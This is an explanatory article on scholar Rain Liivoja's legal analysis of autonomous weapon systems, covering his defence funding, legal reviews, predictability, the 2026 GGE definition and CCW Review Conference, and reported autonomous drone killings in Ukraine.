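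In the same article he argued that Australia needs to invest in defence technology because it has a huge territory and long sea approaches to defend with a small force. He described the research centre as supporting the development of "useful gadgets" for the military, from self-navigating aircraft to weapons that need no "real-time human trigger-puller". His group's job was to help ensure that these systems met legal and ethical standards, so that people could trust them. At the programme's launch in 2019 he had also said that autonomous systems may be more reliable than people in some high-risk situations and so save lives.

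All of this assumes that the machines will be built. Someone who wants a ban on autonomous weapon systems could fairly object that a centre set up to deliver such technology was unlikely to pay for five years of research into whether Australia should have it. Funding can narrow what researchers study in this way even if nobody alters a conclusion. The relationship with the centre was also close. Jason Scholz, who had attended the 2019 GGE as the centre's chief executive, was one of Liivoja's co-authors on a 2022 article about a method for ethical AI in defence.

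No critic seems to have accused Liivoja or his group in print of tailoring their findings, and they did not hide their funding sources. Massingham's author page at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists the research centre as a source of the group's funding and carries a disclaimer that her views are her own. Working with the military also has a practical benefit, because states seldom publish their legal reviews and a scholar who refused all contact with defence ministries would know little about how they carry them out.

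An older University of Queensland profile of Liivoja ends with a notice that he does not teach in courses sponsored by the Confucius Institute, which the Chinese government backs, or the Ramsay Centre, a private foundation that funds degrees in Western civilisation. Both had drawn protests at Australian universities over donors' influence on teaching. The notice gives no reasons and is missing from his newer profile. He evidently thought that a sponsor could compromise a course, yet he accepted defence money for research. The two positions are compatible if the researchers choose their own questions and publish whatever they find, but outsiders cannot easily check who chose the questions.

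Readers can check whether he ever reaches conclusions that armed forces would rather not hear. One example is his view that medical staff lose their special protection when they enhance soldiers in ways that harm the enemy, though he reached it while on a Swiss fellowship. A more telling example is an article he published with Netta Goussac in July 2026, although the defence programme had ended two years earlier. Australia had spent years promoting legal reviews in Geneva, with his help, and the article's title calls them "essential but insufficient" for military AI.

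## What does he argue about autonomous weapons and military AI?

Liivoja does not regard autonomous weapon systems as unlawful in themselves. In most of his writing on them, he asks what the existing law of armed conflict requires of states that acquire such weapons and commanders who launch them.

### The group's view in 2020

An early version of this approach appears in *Autonomous weapon systems*, an explainer that the University of Queensland's Law and the Future of War group put online in October 2020. It has no named author, so it is evidence of the group's position but not necessarily of Liivoja's on every point.

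The group saw autonomy as a matter of degree. It considered no weapon "fully" autonomous, because somebody always decides when and where to activate it and what it is for. The group considered the phrase "killer robots" sensationalist. It also disliked the word "lethal" in this context, because it saw no legal significance in whether a weapon is meant to be used against people or equipment.

Governments defined autonomous weapons very differently. The American definition depends only on what a weapon can do once activated, so it includes machines that have existed for decades, such as the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. In 2018 China proposed much stricter criteria, including that nobody can stop the weapon, that it strikes indiscriminately and that it learns beyond what people expect. No existing weapon met these criteria. The group suspected that some participants in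 the debate had chosen a definition to suit the regulation they wanted.

It traced much of the dispute over legality to a habit of treating the machine as if it were a soldier. The group argued, as Estonia did in its 2019 statement to the GGE, that the people who plan and decide on attacks have the duty to tell civilians from fighters, and that they must take into account how the weapon is likely to behave.

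After nearly seven years of UN talks, states had not even agreed on what they were trying to regulate. In the explainer, the group called the prospects of a meaningful consensus "increasingly bleak".

### How sure a commander has to be

In "Are autonomous weapons systems prohibited?", Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues argued that the general legal rules apply to these weapons until states ban them. They took no position on whether states should ban them. The post appeared on the blog of the defence research centre that funded their programme, and the University of Queensland dates it to 9 September 2020.

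Those rules forbid weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and weapons expected to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The test is the weapon's normal intended use, so neither a far-fetched lawful use nor a freak accident determines whether it is lawful. A particular autonomous weapon system might fail this test, but there is no reason every one must.

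Campaigners for a ban often cite the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Liivoja and his colleagues thought it had little relevance to weapons after 1977, when states wrote the general rules on weapons into the Additional Protocols. This is one of their weaker points, because Additional Protocol I repeats the clause in its first article, which suggests that the drafters still saw a use for it.

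A commander can also misuse a lawful weapon. She must attack only lawful targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage she expects, and take feasible precautions. It is fairly easy to judge whether an attack with a bayonet meets these requirements, but when a machine picks its own target, that judgment depends on how well she can foresee what the machine will do.

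The law has never fixed how confident a commander must be about what a weapon will do. Liivoja and his colleagues suggest the standard of a reasonable military commander, which lawyers already use for judgements about civilian harm. If a commander fires a well-tested artillery shell at a verified target far from any civilians, nobody will hold her responsible if it misfires and kills some. But some autonomous weapon systems may be so unpredictable that no commander could lawfully use them.

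Their main example is a ground system that finds and attacks armed vehicles but cannot clearly recognise people. A state has tested and approved it. Using it in a patrolled zone with no civilians raises no legal problem. In farming country where people carry guns against predators, the commander would have to adjust its settings. Using it in a crowded city with high crime and unrest would be legally doubtful. The state's approval of the system therefore cannot settle whether a particular use is lawful.

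In 2021 Liivoja and Ann Väljataga edited *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a book on programs that operate in computer networks without a person directing each step.

### Are legal reviews enough?

The example of the armed vehicles depends on the state having reviewed the weapon properly, which is a lot to assume. Reviewers cannot test complex software against everything it might meet on a battlefield, and autonomous weapon systems are most useful where an operator cannot step in, for instance when the enemy has cut communications. The 2020 explainer described the testing of such software as an unsolved problem and questioned whether every state would review its weapons properly.

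Liivoja has worked on this mainly through Australia's expert meetings. He and Copeland reported on the third, held in Geneva, in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), whose contributors included people from the ICRC, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and several universities. He and Sean Watts also introduced a series of blog posts on the subject, which includes the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*. Legal reviews have a practical appeal for someone who has watched the GGE for years, because a state can improve its own procedure without anyone else's consent.

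In their July 2026 article, he and Netta Goussac nevertheless called reviews "essential but insufficient". The group's example helps to explain why, since a reviewer could approve the armed-vehicle system for normal use and a commander could still send it into the city. Software updates can also quickly make a review out of date. And a state may never review decision-support software, even if an officer accepts its suggestions within seconds.

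Article 36 also binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have never joined, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the GGE's last day in September 2026, Turkey accepted a paragraph on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state would carry them out in line with its own obligations.

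Governments have tried to cover the rest of military AI with voluntary principles. The American list from 2020, for example, requires AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Liivoja's 2025 policy note is about how such principles fit with existing law. This needs care, because a principle that merely repeats a legal duty can make the duty look voluntary too. The UN guide he co-wrote that year covers the stage after a state joins the CCW, when it must put the treaty into effect.

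### Predictability, and a munition that hunts radars

Liivoja's paper on predictability, which the *Australian Army Journal* has accepted, addresses how well anyone must be able to foresee a weapon's behaviour, a question the 2020 article left open. GGE delegates repeatedly considered requiring autonomous weapon systems to be "adequately predictable", but never agreed on it. According to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the term began as a technical description and became a proposed rule during the talks. National policies on military AI mostly avoid the term.

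The paper distinguishes technical from operational predictability. In the usual sense of these terms, a system is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if its user can foresee what it will do in a real setting, where the surroundings and the enemy keep changing.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, shows that a weapon can be technically predictable and still have unpredictable effects in use. Its operators launch it from behind the battle zone towards a chosen area, where it circles, searches for radar signals and attacks the source without further instructions. If it struck the right kind of radar in 97 of 100 trials, it would be highly predictable in the technical sense. But a commander who sends it on a two-hour patrol does not know which radar it will hit, or when. If the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a market after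 the launch, the munition may work exactly as it did in the trials and kill the shoppers. The commander would need a smaller area, a shorter patrol or better information about who is there, because more trials would not help.

Liivoja finds two points in favour of a predictability standard. It has a basis in existing law, since nobody can weigh civilian harm without first predicting it, and it can be assessed technically. But these points support different kinds of predictability, because trials mainly measure technical predictability, while a lawful attack depends at least as much on operational predictability.

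He also sees four difficulties. First, the term is open-ended, because "adequately predictable" could refer to the Harpy's flight path, the type of target, the individual target or the number of deaths. Second, criteria are hard to set in advance, because a 3 per cent failure rate might be acceptable over open sea but not near an airport. Third, armed forces gain from being unpredictable to the enemy, who could switch off radars if they knew what the Harpy targets, or put a decoy transmitter where a strike would do harm. Fourth, predictability is closely connected with reliability, traceability and explainability. A munition that fails one time in ten is unreliable, but a commander who knows the failure rate can plan for it.

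The point about the enemy is the easiest to answer, since a rule could require a weapon to be predictable only to its own user. Setting criteria for how predictable it must be is harder. A fixed number would be wrong for many battlefields, but without one the decision would again depend on the judgement of a reasonable commander, as it did in Liivoja and his colleagues' 2020 work.

He concludes that any future instrument should spell out what predictability requires, not just use the word. For the Harpy, such a rule might require the user to know what kinds of objects it can strike and to limit where and for how long it searches. This would be better than an undefined term, but delegates would probably find it harder to agree on, because each government can interpret an undefined term in its own way. Turkey did so openly in September 2026, when it stated for the record that references to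 control and human judgement in the GGE's report set no new legal standard.

### Defining the weapon

In August 2026, Liivoja wrote a post about these issues called "Crunch time". On 4 September, the GGE adopted a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system by consensus, which had seemed unlikely in 2020. In October, he wrote another post, "Words (don't come easy)", about definitions, for the blog Opinio Juris.

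Paragraph 25 of its report describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In August the ICRC (2026) had called the draft definition "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

This definition is much closer to the broad American one than to China's proposal of 2018. Before it was adopted, the Chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The Harpy, which targets radars, presumably qualifies because it can kill the people operating them. A ship's automatic gun would also qualify if it could shoot down a crewed aircraft. The word "lethal", to which the group had objected, therefore excludes very few systems.

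The Chair also distinguished between a category of targets, from which the system selects, and a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A Harpy that may attack any radar in an area selects from a category, so it still fits the description.

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, is less satisfied with the wording. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he compares it with earlier drafts, such as the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS (2025), which required a "functionally integrated" combination. That phrase excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where many sensors can send data to many weapons, it may be impossible to say beforehand which components make up the weapon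 system. Equipment that could contribute to an attack might then need a legal review.

Sari accepts that this breadth is not necessarily a flaw. It might address part of Goussac and Liivoja's concern, since reviews would then cover some software that is not itself a weapon. But reviewers who examine each component separately could still miss how the whole network behaves.

In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) prefers to base the definition on how the operator and the system divide the work. He also argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object the system selects. This poses a problem for the 2020 position, because a commander who launches a Harpy has no particular radar to verify, only a type of radar that may be somewhere in the area. Liivoja and his colleagues ask whether the commander can be reasonably confident of the outcome when she launches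 it. If Sari is right, her duty to verify does not end at launch.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress in the talks. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which is sympathetic to a treaty, reports that early in the week a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

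The conference overran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. At about two in the morning, the draft text would have had states "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both had gone by half past three. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

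In 2020 the group was too pessimistic about definitions but broadly right about regulation. It thought a non-binding instrument might emerge if states could first agree on the basic concepts, and such an instrument still looks like the most likely result under the consensus rule. The outcome also illustrates Liivoja's complaint about undefined labels, since everyone could accept the word "instrument" largely because nobody had said what it meant.

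Supporters of a treaty may now turn to other forums. Kmentt (2026), Austria's ambassador in Geneva, had already argued in *Remarks by Ambassador Kmentt at the ASEAN Regional Forum* for using several, including the UN General Assembly, where every member state takes part. Kmentt pointed out that the GGE's focus on the law of armed conflict leaves out human rights, international criminal law and the spread of cheap autonomous weapons. The group's 2020 texts have much the same limits. They cover how an army may lawfully use such a weapon, but not what to do when a police force or a militia gets one.

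### After the first killings

By the time of the conference, autonomous weapons had reportedly killed both soldiers and civilians. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. In July 2026 another autonomous weapon killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

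The 2020 explainer had dismissed fears of killer robots "running amok" as unrealistic. The Bakhmut attack did not quite fit that description, because people chose the area and launched the swarm. By the group's reasoning, they acted lawfully only if they had good grounds to expect that the drones would not attack anyone protected by the law. Kokhanovskyy's remark is not reassuring, because "everything" in a combat zone can include medics, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender.

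This danger is a good reason to treat people and equipment differently, though the group saw no legal need to. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapon systems. The ICRC's August working paper had also recommended prohibiting systems designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature. A military radar remains a lawful target whatever its crew does, but a soldier who surrenders does not, and a sensor may not detect the surrender. Such a ban would probably allow a Harpy aimed at military radars, but it would prohibit the Bakhmut swarm.

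Liivoja and his colleagues could reply that the law already forbids a commander from launching drones if she cannot expect them to spare protected people. But outsiders could more easily check whether she had used a banned weapon than whether she had been reasonably confident in a permitted one. The ban would also have difficult cases, since the armed vehicles in the group's example usually have people inside.

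Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more concerned with what happens after a mistake. He argues that rules built on individual human intent fall short when a weapon adapts in ways that people cannot follow. The group's view that legal duties stay with the planners establishes who must take care before an attack, but leaves open who is responsible for any deaths if the planners did take care.

In the artillery example, nobody is responsible, which seems fair for a rare accident with a familiar shell. That is harder to accept on a larger scale. If an army launches 10,000 drones and one in a thousand attacks the wrong target, there will be about ten such mistakes, even though every commander may have acted reasonably. The state could be made to pay for any resulting deaths whether or not anyone was at fault, but that would require a new rule.
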